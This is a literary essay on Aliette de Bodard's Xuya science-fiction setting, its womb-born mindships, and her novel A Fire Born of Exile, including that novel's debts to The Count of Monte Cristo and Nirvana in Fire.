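# Aliette de Bodard's A Fire Born of Exile and the Mindships of Xuya

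## The Xuya setting and the invention of mindships, 2007 to 2022

*A Fire Born of Exile* (2023) is a space-opera novel by the French-American writer Aliette de Bodard. It retells Alexandre Dumas's *The Count of Monte Cristo* among Vietnamese-inspired empires in space, and it belongs to Xuya, a shared setting in which she had been publishing stories since 2007. Many of the characters in Xuya are mindships, spaceships that house an artificial intelligence, called a Mind, that a woman carried and gave birth to. A mindship has a name, lives for centuries, and has mostly human relatives, to whom she may be a daughter, a sister or a great-aunt. De Bodard had been writing about such families for more than a decade before the novel.

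De Bodard has a Vietnamese mother and a French father. According to *Aliette de Bodard*, a 2021 Locus interview, she was born in New York in 1982, has lived in Paris since the age of one, apart from two years in London as a teenager, and took a degree in applied mathematics, electronics and computer science at the École Polytechnique. She writes fiction in English, which is not her first language. In her *MIRcon GoH speech*, given at a Spanish convention about seven years into the series, she said that classic science fiction about the conquest of space made her feel like the alien in the story, the odd-looking person with the incomprehensible language. She started Xuya partly to have something else to read.

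The setting began as alternate history. In the chronology in *The Universe of Xuya*, de Bodard's guide to the series, history diverges in 1411, when the eunuchs of the Ming court, who want sea trade, defeat the isolationist Confucian scholars. While a Chinese fleet is hunting Japanese pirates, typhoons carry it across the Bering Strait to Alaska. Later expeditions work down the Pacific coast until they meet the Aztec (Mexica) empire, which trades them jade for gunpowder. When Columbus reaches Hispaniola in 1492, a loose alliance of Chinese and Mexica already defends the mainland, and Spain gains little beyond the Caribbean islands and Florida. Xuya is the Chinese colony on the west coast, which declares independence around 1810. About a decade later, a new Vietnamese dynasty expels the French and the Chinese from Đại Việt, as Vietnam was then called, which never comes under Chinese rule again.

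The earliest story on her list, "The Lost Xuyan Bride" (2007), is set in 2005 of this timeline and has no starships. According to the guide, twenty-first-century engineers later develop the Minds, which can pilot ships into deep space and so make it possible to settle other worlds. Confucian empires settle these worlds, and scholars administer the planets. The basic unit of these societies is the lineage, an extended family with a recognised head, shared property and duties between generations. The main duty is filial piety, the respect, obedience and care that people owe to their parents and elders. Sentient ships normally belong to lineages too.

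De Bodard asks readers not to call the recent stories Chinese. A few early ones do have protagonists of Chinese descent in a Chinese-style empire, but she bases everything published from 2013 onwards on Vietnamese culture, specifically that of the Kinh, or Việt, the majority people from whom she descends. The two cultures have similarities, she writes, and that does not make them interchangeable. (The change was under way a little before her cut-off: in 2012 she was already describing one story as being about Vietnamese in space.)

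### How a Mind comes to be

A Mind begins as an organic artificial intelligence that someone designs and places in a woman's womb, and physicians monitor the pregnancy. Minds live for hundreds of years because, de Bodard told her Spanish audience, creating one is so much trouble that the designers might as well make it last.

Labour is the dangerous part, and a specialist called a birth-master attends it. In "Ship's Brother" (2012), the mother goes to the ship for the delivery. The most graphic account is in "The Waiting Stars" (2013), in Lightspeed's reprint, where an enemy of the Empire shows girls a propaganda film of a birth. A woman in pain hurries down a pulsing corridor with a physician who begs her to be strong for the good of the Empire. She loses a great deal of blood, and he draws out something shaped roughly like a baby with an oversized head, but with cables and sharp angles.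 Afterwards she stares past the camera, drooling, her hands in spasm. The girls wonder whether the film is a fake. A reviewer at Kara.Reviews, in *The Waiting Stars*, thought the story left this open and referred readers to "Shipbirth" (2011) for an answer. De Bodard has said she put the danger there on purpose, so that much is real in Xuya.

The newborn Mind then goes into the heartroom, the chamber at the centre of the ship, where racks of connectors join her to the hull, engines and sensors. An adult Mind lies there in a cradle. She has a huge globe-shaped head covered in cables and veins, and many arms, each gripping a rack. She can alter what visitors to the heartroom see and appear to them as she likes. The mother stays on board for the first few years to bring up the young Mind. One family in "The Waiting Stars" keeps a recording of such a childhood, in which the mother tells stories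 and the young ship tries to copy the words in scrolling text on her walls, laughing whenever she gets them right.

### Why de Bodard invented them

In a 2015 interview, *Aliette de Bodard's Way*, de Bodard told Centamore that mindships came from combining the work of the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks with her discontent with the way science fiction handled motherhood. In Banks's Culture novels, immensely capable artificial intelligences called Minds run starships and habitats. De Bodard wanted a society in which giving birth was dangerous, but a civilisation with advanced technology would surely have stopped women from dying in childbirth. She therefore kept human birth safe and made giving birth to ships dangerous. Because women bear the ships, the ships also have brothers and sisters.

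De Bodard explained her discontent in the Spanish speech. Families are mostly absent from science fiction, she argued, and when they do appear, the plot tends to kill them so that the hero can leave home. Before a convention panel in 2013, she had tried to list books with mothers as characters in their own right, and found almost none even after asking for help on social media. Her good example was Cordelia Naismith in Lois McMaster Bujold's *Barrayar*, who gives birth during the novel and goes on to help rescue her child, and her bad one was Amidala in *Star Wars*, who dies having twins in a culture that has mastered spaceflight. She told Locus that she had picked up the habit herself, and that when she begins to write a mother, part of her thinks the woman should be dead.

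So she set out to write what she called space soap opera, or domestic science fiction, with aunts, uncles and cousins in it. Long-lived ships gave her problems that no existing family has, such as how sibling rivalry works when one sibling will outlive the other by centuries. She could also ask what it is like to have a great-aunt who knew your great-grandparents and will know your grandchildren as adults, and how a family grieves when she dies. De Bodard also said that family is both restrictive and comforting, and that she leans towards the comfort because the genre neglects it. This declared bias matters when one reads the fiction as a picture of how people might live with machines.

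She gave these explanations after the fact. She was already writing about wombs and ships before she had her first child in 2013, a year in which she says much of her writing concerned motherhood. "The Shipmaker" appeared in 2010 and "Shipbirth" in 2011.

### Artificial intelligence or human brain

Readers disagree about what a mindship is. A 2017 Goodreads review describes the ships of "The Waiting Stars" as "powered by the brains and bodies of people" who have become a permanent part of the vessel. Anne McCaffrey's well-known *The Ship Who Sang*, which began as a short story in 1961, has the same premise. McCaffrey imagined starships as a new life for severely disabled people. Her heroine, Helva, is a human whose body is sealed in a life-support shell wired to the ship's controls, and she flies with a mobile human partner known as a "brawn".

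De Bodard's Minds are artificial intelligences, and she has consistently described them that way: as "artificial intelligences carried in a human womb" in the speech, "large AIs" in the guide, and an organic artificial intelligence in the 2015 interview. They are artificial in her fiction too. The thing that the physician delivers in the film has cables in it at birth, and the plot of "The Waiting Stars" depends on a Mind's thoughts being data that someone can compress and broadcast to another planet.

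Unlike a Mind, Helva was a human child before she was a ship, and the technology rescues somebody who already exists. A Mind is made for the ship from the start and has no earlier human life to lose or remember. Her ties to humanity come through the mother who carries her and stays to raise her, and through that mother's relatives, whereas Helva's closest tie, to her brawn, starts as a job.

But the mistake is understandable, because Minds have veins and heads, everybody addresses them as kin, and the phrase "organic artificial intelligence" is vague. One blog review, *Interzone 241* (2012), mistook the ship in "Ship's Brother" for a daughter designed to be the vessel's navigator, and found that the story didn't make much sense by itself.

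### "Ship's Brother"

That story, which the British magazine *Interzone* published in July 2012, shows the danger of ship birth through one family. The mother narrates, addressing her son, whose sister is a ship, as "you". The extract that de Bodard posted before publication begins, "You never liked your sister."

The mother knows when her son's dislike started. He had just turned eight. He had stayed up all night for Tết, the lunar new year, and refused his uncles' red envelopes of money, telling her he was no longer a child who needed toys and sweets. Khi Phach was away on a merchant voyage to the Twenty-Third Planet, so she says she had no choice but to take the boy with her to the ship. He was quiet and well behaved, and the birth-master would have attendants to mind him. In this society, women who have had an ordinary child owe the empire a Mind, and delivering one can wreck the mother's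 own mind. The boy was there for the delivery, and it frightened him.

He is a good son by the standards of his culture, and he tries to get over his fear. He lies awake thinking about filial piety and family duty, and he prays to his ancestors and to the bodhisattva Quan Âm for strength. He knows how he should behave towards his sister, but he still fears her and can't make himself like her. This also strains his relationship with his mother, who loves the child he cannot bear to be near. Her narration is partly an accusation and partly a defence of herself, since she brought him on board.

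The ship's name, *The Fisherman's Song*, comes from a Vietnamese folktale, and de Bodard remarked that anyone who knew the tale would see why she chose it. In iono.fm's retelling, *The Ugly Boatman*, a lonely fisherman called Trương Chi plays the bamboo flute beautifully, but he is ugly and the village girls shun him. A rich man's daughter, Mị Nương, falls sick with longing for the music. In the usual ending, she loses her longing when she sees his face, and the fisherman dies of love. *The Princess and the Fisherman* (Aveling, 2019) traces retellings from a Chinese source to twentieth-century French, and lovesickness is central to them. The boy in de Bodard's story meets the ship's body first, and the parallel is presumably that a ship, too, can have a lovely voice and a body that repels people.

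The story is about the mother as much as the children. In *Ship's Brother artwork*, de Bodard (2012) admired Jim Burns's illustration but regretted that he had dressed her main character in white, which in Vietnam suits young unmarried girls. The character had been a mother for some time, and was the kind of protagonist de Bodard would soon fail to find for her convention panel.

### "The Waiting Stars"

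In "Ship's Brother", a family member is horrified by ship birth, while in "The Waiting Stars", which won a Nebula Award, an enemy power feels that horror and acts on it.

The story has two strands. In the first, a young woman named Lan Nhen travels to a graveyard of captured mindships deep in the territory of the Galactic Federation, whose people the Dai Viet call Outsiders. She has come for *The Turtle's Citadel*, a ship who is her great-aunt and who disappeared thirty years before with a shot through the heartroom. Lan Nhen's cousin Cuc, a brilliant technician with poor manners, is helping her. They travel aboard *The Cinnabar Mansions*, their great-great-aunt, who is five hundred years old, calls Lan Nhen "child" and far outranks her. The rest of the family thinks the expedition is mad, but Lan Nhen's reasons are conventional. She believes that no filial daughter leaves a relative to rust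 in a foreign cemetery, and that if she cannot save her great-aunt, she can at least bring the body home for a proper funeral.

In the second strand, Catherine and her friend Johanna grow up in the Institution, a boarding school on the Federation's capital world, Prime. They look Dai Viet and remember nothing of their lives before the school. A wealthy church that holds all life sacred pays for their upbringing, and the staff tell them they were rescued from savages. They go hungry when they speak imperfect Galactic. Matron shows them the film of the birth and says the Dai Viet would have made them "brood mares for abominations".

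The girls leave school and apply for work in space, but the authorities turn them all down. Catherine becomes a newswriter and moves in with Jason, a kindly young clerk at the Board for the Protection of Dai Viet Refugees. Johanna kills herself. In the argument that follows, Jason admits that the Board erased the girls' memories. He says it had to, because early captives who kept their memories killed themselves with scissors or broken bottles. He hates the choice but is certain it was right. Catherine notices that the Board never changed the girls' faces, though doing so might have helped them fit in, and Jason tells her that nobody would steal a person's body.

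Meanwhile Lan Nhen has flown a tiny pod through a swarm of defence drones and reached the heartroom, where Outsider machinery covers the Mind, her great-aunt, from end to end. She bows anyway, as the younger to the elder. Cuc works out that the machinery is broadcasting the Mind's thoughts to Prime, and supposes the thoughts are running a terminal somewhere or powering something. The cousins strip the equipment away, replace a burnt connector, cut the transmission and pray.

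On Prime, Catherine wakes feeling that her body is a cage and remembers that she is the ship. The Federation had put captured Minds into human bodies, and this is her second human life. She cut her veins during the first. Johanna was a ship too, and is already beginning a third life as another child in the Institution. Catherine remembers naming herself Mi Chau as the lasers struck, after the princess of legend who unwittingly betrayed her father. The ship's name fits the same legend, in which a golden turtle helps the king build his citadel. She also remembers generations of children running their hands along her corridors and the brush that painted an apricot flower on her hull. Jason begs her to stay, but she goes, though it hurts her. She will never be alone among her relatives, but she will not again have the privacy she had with him, and she expects to be terribly lonely.

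The reversal changes the meaning of the classroom scene. Matron was warning a room full of Minds against giving birth to Minds, and the students were appalled by abominations that included themselves. The Federation's error looks generous because it grants that these beings are persons whose lives matter. But it assumes that a person must want a human body and a human life, and it takes their families and memories to provide one. Jason's sincerity throughout the story makes him worse.

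De Bodard does not refute the film, however. Nothing in the story shows that ship birth is painless or that the woman in the film recovered, and the physician's appeal to the good of the Empire raises the question of how freely she agreed. De Bodard answers the film with another recording, which Lan Nhen remembers, of her great-grandmother laughing and telling stories to her infant daughter, *Turtle's Citadel*. The mother who lies ruined on a table in the film took part in the same practice. Catherine herself, before she knows what she is, wonders whether it might not have been so bad in return for being loved.

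### From infant to wife

The other fiction of these years gives Minds different roles in a family. "The Shipmaker" (2010), which won a British Science Fiction Association Award, follows a designer who must have a ship's body ready for the Mind that another woman is carrying. The novella *On a Red Station, Drifting* (2012) concerns a space station whose failing Mind is the Honoured Ancestress of the family living inside her. As she fails, the family loses both its matriarch and its life support. De Bodard considered a Hollywood-style ending in which the station blew up, but decided that this made no sense for a story about relatives who dislike one another and have to share a home. Drage (2024) discusses the novella with two other Xuya works in *The Planetary Humanism of European Women's Science Fiction*. In *The Citadel of Weeping Pearls* (2015), a mindship is the granddaughter of an empress.

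The later ships have more life outside the lineage. *The Tea Master and the Detective* (2018) recasts Sherlock Holmes with a ship as Watson. The ship, *The Shadow's Child*, is a former troop transport traumatised by war. According to Publishers Weekly, she scrapes a living in the Scattered Pearls Belt, a provincial backwater, by mixing drugs that help travellers endure deep space. The mindship in *Seven of Infinities* (2020) is a retired thief passing as respectable. At the start of *The Red Scholar's Wake* (2022), the ship Rice Fish has just lost her wife, the leader of a pirate fleet. She offers a marriage of convenience to Xích Si, a human scavenger whom the pirates have captured, and the book follows their romance. Xích Si has no blood tie to Rice Fish and becomes her family by accepting the offer, when refusing could mean being sold into servitude.

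## The novel of 2023: its story and its debt to The Count of Monte Cristo

*A Fire Born of Exile* appeared on 12 October 2023, the year after *The Red Scholar's Wake*. Gollancz published it in Britain, Europe and the Commonwealth, and JABberwocky, de Bodard's American literary agency, published it in North America. It has new characters and a self-contained plot, so readers can start with it. On her page for the novel, de Bodard describes it as a romantic space opera rather than a mystery, and as "a sapphic Nirvana in Fire/Count of Monte Cristo".

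De Bodard told Thornton (2023), in *Interview with Aliette de Bodard (A FIRE BORN OF EXILE)*, that stories of revenge and disguise had always fascinated her. She wanted to tell this one from three points of view: a wronged scholar, the daughter of one of her tormentors, and a technologist who would rather stay out of everything. She also made most of the major characters women, including the villains.

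### The story

The Scattered Pearls Belt has been under military rule since the uprising failed. Two women, Prefect Đức and General Tuyết, run it. Đức, the civil administrator, was a judge and a feared interrogator during the repression, and Tuyết commands the soldiers. According to Salon Futura's review of the novel, they mean to prevent another revolt however many innocent people suffer.

Quỳnh was one of the innocents, a naive young scholar tricked into expressing sympathy with the rebels. Đức sentenced her to death by airlock. Guts of Sea, a mindship under the same sentence, picked her up, and the two spent years planning their revenge. A mob killed the woman who had taught Quỳnh and taken her side.

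The novel opens after all this, with Đức's teenage daughter Minh sneaking out to a festival, the Tiger Games. Her mother is grooming her for a scholar's career she doesn't want. She goes with her best friend, Heart's Sorrow, the general's mindship son. In the panic after an incident at the games, bandits try to kidnap Minh, and Quỳnh, a stranger to her, saves her. Quỳnh now calls herself the Alchemist of Streams and Hills and passes for a rich, well-connected poet from the imperial court. The rescue gets her into the Belt's ruling circle. Her attention also gives Minh some confidence and, according to Publishers Weekly's *A Fire Born of Exile* (2023), makes her suspicious of her mother's government.

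Hoà, the technologist, is the younger sister of the woman the mob killed. She is nearly destitute and has tried to avoid the notice of important people since her sister's death. She runs a repair business with another sister, who has accepted a job from Minh and her friends to repair Minh's great-aunt, a badly damaged mindship called Flowers at the Gates of the Lords. That sister is ill, so Hoà has to take over the work, although she knows little about mindships. She runs into Quỳnh at her dead sister's shrine. The two are attracted to each other at once, and Quỳnh agrees to teach her.

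The affair interferes with the revenge for which Quỳnh had been prepared to die. She does not think she deserves trust or a future. "Love is an emotion with a future," she says in a line quoted by one reader in NetGalley's *Member Reviews*, and she asks what future the two of them have. Later she feels at home with Hoà, and even puts her own child at risk so that Hoà can meet her. But Hoà works for the teenagers whom Quỳnh is deceiving, and for a long time the women avoid asking each other awkward questions. They fall out when the answers emerge, but reconcile by the end.

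Quỳnh easily brings down the general, Tuyết, by revealing that Tuyết once had a lover who was a serial killer, and that the authorities knew about him and did nothing. The prefect, Đức, is much harder to bring down. Quỳnh has evidence that Đức imposed punishments harsher than the law allowed, including executions where the penalty was exile, and Quỳnh's own sentence was one of these. (The exile in the title may be partly the lawful penalty she never received.) The evidence isn't enough, and an attempt to turn Minh against her mother also fails.

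The StoryGraph reader lizshayne, in *A Fire Born of Exile by Aliette de Bodard*, noticed two kinds of legal corruption in the book: hiding the guilty from justice and using justice to be unjust. The general's offence looks like the first kind and the prefect's like the second, which would help explain why the general falls and the prefect doesn't. Nobody at court has a reason to defend a serial killer, but the empire regarded Prefect Đức's victims as rebels, and her severity presumably served it well.

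The crisis comes when an Imperial Censor, a court official, arrives to make Đức the head of her family's lineage. Dear Author's *A Fire Born of Exile by Aliette de Bodard* describes the last chapters as a series of setbacks in which the plotters appeal once more to the villain's better nature, or let her talk, and end up captive or poisoned. But Đức has underestimated Flowers at the Gates of the Lords. Afterwards people avoid dealing with much of what happened, and the promises of change do not convince even the characters. Quỳnh and Hoà get their happy ending soon after the crisis. Minh escapes her mother's control and decides to have a child, a mindship.

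### Dantès and Quỳnh

Dumas published *The Count of Monte Cristo* as a serial between 1844 and 1846. Its hero, Edmond Dantès, is a nineteen-year-old sailor in Marseille who in 1815 is about to become a captain and marry his fiancée, Mercédès. Danglars, a jealous shipmate, and Fernand, a rival for Mercédès, denounce him anonymously as a supporter of Napoleon. The prosecutor, Villefort, discovers that Dantès is carrying a letter that would expose Villefort's father, Noirtier, as a Bonapartist, so he destroys it and sends Dantès to an island prison for life without a trial. An old priest there educates Dantès and tells him where to find a treasure. Dantès escapes after fourteen years and eventually enters Paris society as the immensely rich Count of Monte Cristo. By then Danglars is a banker, Fernand a general and a count, and Villefort the royal prosecutor. Dantès exposes Fernand's betrayal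 of a foreign ruler, and Fernand shoots himself. Villefort goes mad after his second wife, a poisoner, kills herself and their young son. The boy's death makes Dantès wonder whether he has gone too far, so he spares Danglars and sails away with Haydée, a young woman who loves him.

Readers disagree about how much of this de Bodard kept. According to SF Encyclopedia's *de Bodard, Aliette*, the novel "extensively reprises the central narrative line" of Dumas. Salon Futura considered it less of a retelling than Gwyneth Jones's *Spirit* (2008), another space opera based on *The Count of Monte Cristo*, and one NetGalley reader who loves Dumas rejected the comparison. Regina, a reviewer on Goodreads' *A Fire Born of Exile* page, makes the most detailed case for a close debt. She found that the novel keeps Dumas's web of connections between characters in a much shorter book, and that it gives more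 room to the characters based on Villefort's family than to those based on Fernand's.

Regina's point suggests that Đức is modelled on Villefort and Tuyết on Fernand. De Bodard does not match her characters with Dumas's in this way, so any closer pairing is an inference, but several are easy to see. Like Villefort, Đức is a jurist who condemned an innocent person during a political emergency and then rose in office. Tuyết and Fernand are both generals, and both fall when an old scandal becomes public. Minh, like Villefort's daughter Valentine, has a murderous stepmother. Minh's incapacitated great-aunt resembles Noirtier, who can communicate only with his eyes after a stroke but still protects Valentine.

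The two false charges are alike too. Dantès was carrying a letter and Quỳnh did say something sympathetic about the rebels, but neither was a conspirator. Their escapes also seem alike, since in both books the authorities dispose of someone who survives. Dantès gets out of prison by taking a dead man's place in a burial sack, which the guards throw into the sea, and smugglers pick him up. Quỳnh's executioners put her out of an airlock, and a condemned ship finds her.

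The kidnapping also comes from Dumas. During the Carnival in Rome, Monte Cristo arranges for bandits to seize Fernand's son Albert and then stages his rescue, and the grateful young man introduces him to Parisian society. De Bodard keeps the festival, the bandits and the grateful child, but reviewers describe the attack on Minh as real and do not suggest that Quỳnh arranged it. If she did not, their friendship begins with Quỳnh actually helping Minh, and she is guilty only of how she later uses it.

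De Bodard leaves out a good deal of The Count of Monte Cristo. Dantès has three principal enemies while Quỳnh has two, and there seems to be no equivalent of the banker he ruins through the financial markets. Regina missed the Count's many disguises and the scene in which he tells his guests a frightening story, apparently unaware that some of them committed the crime in it. The novel also starts at the return instead of covering the long imprisonment first, though another NetGalley reader had expected the whole arc. De Bodard fills in the earlier years through memories, so the reader meets the glamorous Alchemist first and only gradually learns what happened to her.

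### Nirvana in Fire

The second model, *Nirvana in Fire* (2015), also starts with the return. It is a 54-episode Chinese television drama set at an imperial court. Its hero, Lin Shu, is a young officer when the emperor destroys his army, which rivals at court have accused of treason. He survives, but with a different face and ruined health. Twelve years later he returns to the capital as the strategist Mei Changsu and works in secret to put his friend Prince Jing on the throne and clear the army's name.

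De Bodard had drawn on both models before. She told Lightspeed that an earlier novel, set in a ruined Paris, was a homage to French literature of the period, including *The Count of Monte Cristo*. In an interview on SFF Chronicles, she said *Nirvana in Fire* had been on her mind when she wrote a chess scene between a princess and her mother in the fantasy novella *Fireheart Tiger*.

Some elements of Quỳnh's story probably come from the drama rather than from Dumas. Monte Cristo mostly wants his enemies to suffer and uses the law when it suits him, while Mei Changsu wants the state to admit that it condemned innocent people. Like the Count, Quỳnh wants to ruin her enemies, but she does this partly by collecting proof of unlawful sentences, and the decisive scenes take place before an official of the court. Her health is also more like Mei Changsu's. Regina noted that she suffers from post-traumatic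 stress and chronic illness behind her confident manner, whereas Dantès comes back from prison stronger than he went in. A NetGalley reader who came to the book because of the drama found Quỳnh not exactly like Mei Changsu, but comparable in the complexity and subtlety of her plan.

Her plan works much less well than the Count's. The blog review *A Fire Born of Exile, Aliette de Bodard*, on It Doesn't Have To Be Right…, says that Dantès had it much easier. A Goodreads reviewer compared the book to a heist film in which everything goes wrong from the first minute.

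### A partner, a lover and a family

Part of the trouble is that Quỳnh shares her revenge with the mindship Guts of Sea, who was under the same death sentence and is angrier than she is. Monte Cristo has servants and hired criminals, but he alone decides who suffers and when to stop. In *enne📚 reviewed A Fire Born of Exile by Aliette de Bodard*, enne writes that the ship will tear everything down at any cost, while Hoà gives Quỳnh something to live for. If Quỳnh gives up her revenge, she lets down Guts of Sea, who saved her life.

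Love also enters the story earlier than it does in Dumas. It affects Monte Cristo's plans once, when Mercédès begs him not to kill her son in a duel, but his future with Haydée begins only when his revenge is over. Hoà appears while Quỳnh is still carrying out her plan. As a sister of the dead teacher, Hoà has her own grievance. She lost as much to the repression as many avengers do but doesn't want revenge, so Quỳnh can't dismiss her as someone who doesn't understand. In a passage that a Goodreads reader quoted, Quỳnh marvels that Hoà has seen the worst of the world and still chooses to be kind, and concludes that she herself will never have that strength.

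The largest change is that Đức's power rests on her family as well as her office. Flowers at the Gates of the Lords is legally the head of the lineage and controls its money, but she has been out of action since the uprising, and Đức has acted as head in her place. Đức might lose her post as prefect over evidence of illegal sentences, but she would keep her authority over her relatives as a mother and acting head of household.

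Quỳnh therefore tries to use Minh. It Doesn't Have To Be Right… reports that she manipulates the girl towards declaring "unfilial piety", presumably a formal break with her mother. Such a declaration from the child Đức is preparing to succeed her would disgrace Đức among officials who treat filial piety as the basis of good order. Đức's treatment of Minh gives the girl grounds for the declaration, but it has also trained her to obey and left her too browbeaten to make it. Minh would also have to rely on Quỳnh, who is deceiving her with a false name.

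In both of de Bodard's models, a character turns against a guilty relative, which Minh can't do, though neither de Bodard nor her reviewers draw the comparison. Albert de Morcerf and his mother disown Fernand once they know what he did, and he kills himself. In the last episodes of *Nirvana in Fire*, which The Fangirl Verdict's *Open Thread* (2021) recounts, Princess Liyang changes her mind and agrees to present a plea to the emperor about the destroyed army, though her late husband had helped to frame that army. Albert is a grown man who can enlist as a soldier and Liyang is the emperor's sister, but Minh is a teenager living in her mother's house. The only member of the family who outranks Đức is the great-aunt whom Hoà is trying to repair.

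## Mindships as relatives in the novel

That great-aunt, the mindship Flowers at the Gates of the Lords, is Đức's aunt, and Đức can act as head of the lineage only while Flowers stays broken.

Reviewers describe the damage to Flowers in both mechanical and human terms. Publishers Weekly describes Hoà as "fixing a damaged mindship", while Lata, a Goodreads reader, calls Minh's great-aunt "injured". A NetGalley reader who liked Flowers better than anything else in the book uses both kinds of terms in one sentence, calling her bitter and mentally unwell as well as sabotaged and non-functional.

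Hoà at first sees the mindship Flowers as a paid job. But a Mind and her hull make up one body, so working on the hardware also means treating an old woman who has been helpless for years. After work Hoà goes home to look after her sister, and she has more experience of nursing than of working on mindships.

The word "sabotaged" also implies that the damage was deliberate, not bad luck during the rebellion, and the obvious suspect is the niece who took over. Runalong The Shelves, a review blog, describes Đức as ready to attack even her own family.

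Normally a lineage would pay for the treatment of its head. In this one, the person who controls the money would lose her position if the treatment worked, which may be why teenagers have had to arrange the repair. Human families face the same conflict of interest when the guardian of an incapacitated relative is also her heir.

### The Censor's visit

The repair becomes urgent when the Imperial Censor comes to make Đức head of the lineage in her own right. In imperial China and Vietnam, censors investigated misconduct by other officials. If the office is similar in Xuya, the official the court has sent to promote Đức would ordinarily be looking into her record.

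Đức presumably keeps her authority once the Censor has confirmed her, whether or not Flowers recovers. If Flowers recovers before then, the Censor will have no vacancy to fill. It Doesn't Have To Be Right… therefore presents the repair as a race to get Flowers working again in time.

The NetGalley reader who loved Flowers remembered things getting "all trippy" outside the ballroom. Lata remembered a terrifying display of power and anger near the end, which sounds like the same scene. Ships can alter what people see aboard them, so Flowers probably caused the trippiness. It Doesn't Have To Be Right… joked that Đức had underestimated her aunt's "er, power", and the joke works because Flowers has both the rank to overrule her niece and the strength of a starship to enforce her decision.

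A human great-aunt of the same rank, if she were ill, would not have had this strength. This makes the ending less of a victory for the law than it first appears. Flowers was the rightful head of the lineage throughout her illness, but her position did not help her until she was well enough to frighten people.

A furious elder who controls everyone's money may also endanger her younger relatives. De Bodard took up this danger in her next story about a damaged ship, the novella *In the Shadow of the Ship*. *Liz Bourke Reviews In the Shadow of the Ship* (Bourke, 2024) describes a ruined mindship who can act but cannot speak in words. Her family has sent thirty of its children into her dead zones, and none have returned. The heroine, a magistrate, has told no other authority because a report would destroy her family. Both families keep the matter to themselves, though Flowers' relatives wrong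 an elder who cannot defend herself, while the family in the novella protects one who is killing its children.

### Heart's Sorrow

Repairing Flowers seems to be as much Heart's Sorrow's project as Minh's, since Lata describes Minh as helping him. Heart's Sorrow, whose full name is The Fruit of Heart's Sorrow, is the general's son and is not related to Flowers. He may want to help his best friend's great-aunt, or he may feel for her because she is another ship.

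He is a teenager with ambitious parents, much like Minh. The Goodreads reader Janette liked the way he tries to find his own path instead of becoming what his mothers and everyone else expect. Another reader there, Sibil, noticed that he is the only important male character in the novel. (The leading man is a spaceship.)

In her Spanish speech, de Bodard complained that science fiction places a very high value on being alone and forging one's own path, which she thought unwise in dangerous surroundings. Heart's Sorrow also wants his own path, but he looks for it with Minh, and they rebel by helping a sick relative.

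Quỳnh's revenge hurts Heart's Sorrow badly. PlotTrysts, also on Goodreads, points out that she befriends the children of both officials knowing that her kindness will make the betrayal worse. She then exposes his mother, the general. Because he is her son in a society built on lineages, her disgrace is presumably his as well. If he were only her flagship, he would pass to the next general.

### Guts of Sea

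Guts of Sea and Quỳnh are sworn sisters, according to Emily M. on Goodreads. Sworn siblings, who are common in Chinese and Vietnamese stories, are friends who take an oath to treat one another as family. Their obligations can be as heavy as those between blood relatives.

Guts of Sea was herself damaged when she picked up Quỳnh. One NetGalley reader would have preferred a book about Quỳnh's early survival and her repair of a mindship, presumably Guts of Sea. If so, Quỳnh and the ship would owe each other their lives, and the repair would explain how a scholar knows enough about ships to teach Hoà.

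Guts of Sea wants revenge, and she wants her sister Quỳnh to keep wanting it. Emily M. describes the ship as jealous of Hoà and afraid that Hoà will persuade Quỳnh to give up the plan. The two feelings are hard to separate, because if Quỳnh gave up the plan for Hoà, she would also be choosing Hoà over her sister. Dear Author objected that much of what drove the two avengers happened in the past and off the page. Readers therefore see more of the ship's anger than of its cause and can easily take her for the unreasonable one, though her grievance is as good as Quỳnh's and nobody has offered her a new life.

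### The toddlers

Publishers Weekly lists the novel's "cute toddler mindships" among the marvels of the setting, alongside technology that can instantly generate whole worlds. Janette called Moon, one of the young ships, adorable and possibly her favourite character in the book. The young ships are also relevant to the argument because they are too young to be of much use to anybody.

Salon Futura quotes a line in which one character thinks that another, whom the review does not name, "seemed to only think of being wanted in terms of usefulness". The character finds this odd and sad. The reviewer jokes about the Protestant work ethic, but the line also applies to the ships. Starships are extremely useful, and in most fiction one that stops working is scrapped, whereas Flowers is still a great-aunt after years of being no use to anyone.

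Usefulness can matter before a ship is born, however. *The Colonization of Sentient Ships in Recent Science Fiction*, a Den of Geek article on de Bodard's short stories and a novel by Nicky Drayden, notes that some mothers regard bearing a ship as an honour and others as a way to advance in society. A ship whose mother bore her for social advancement was first wanted for her usefulness, even if her mother later came to love her.

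### How the ships come to count as persons

In answers that appear in Reactor's *Aliette de Bodard Talks Endings, Mythology, and Fountain Pens in Reddit AMA* (2020), de Bodard said she had no interest in debating whether artificial intelligences were sentient. She assumed they were and asked what society would look like for them. She made them "family rather than employees" so that they would be part of the fabric of society and very different people would be related to one another.

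Birth and upbringing give the ships a place in a family and make them easier to understand. In Reactor's *Sleeps With Monsters* (2013), de Bodard described a Mind as "basically a hybrid human/supercomputer", with inner workings close to those of humans. She admitted in 2020 that having humans conceive and raise the ships was a bit of a cheat, because it makes them more likely to react as humans would. The jealousy of Guts of Sea and the bitterness of Flowers are easy to understand because de Bodard designed the ships to have such feelings.

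Vietnamese forms of address also help present mindships as relatives. A Salon Futura writer was puzzled by the aunties, big sisters and little sisters in the Xuya books, and correctly guessed that they were related to the many pronouns in Vietnamese. Vietnamese speakers commonly use kinship terms where English has "I" and "you", and choose them by relative age and standing. Neutral words exist, but they sound cold between relatives. Anyone who speaks politely to Flowers therefore has to choose a term for their relationship to her, and every available term makes her somebody's elder.

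The law also treats ships as people who can own property and commit crimes. Flowers can head a lineage and hold the money that goes with it. Guts of Sea was sentenced to death, whereas if ships were only property, an owner could get rid of a faulty one without a judge.

In company, the ships appear as avatars, and humans can appear remotely too. Peter, a Goodreads reader, noted that implants can make a distant person seem to be in the room, and he often couldn't tell what somebody without implants would have seen there. That is a reasonable complaint about the prose, but his confusion also shows that having a ship for a body does little to set mindships apart at a party where some of the human guests may be projections.

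### The ships of Banks, Powell and Leckie

Salon Futura found that de Bodard's ships differ significantly from those of other space opera writers, such as Banks and Powell, because humans bear, raise and educate hers. The comparison fits the books well.

In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, Minds design and build new Minds, who choose their own names, often as jokes. They are citizens and nobody owns them. They also have deep feelings. In *Look to Windward* (2000), a Mind who once ran a warship still grieves for its twin and for the people it killed centuries earlier. But no human knew these Minds when they were young. The Culture's humans are more like well-loved guests and depend on the Minds for nearly everything, whereas in the Belt a ship depends on a poor technologist with a sick sister.

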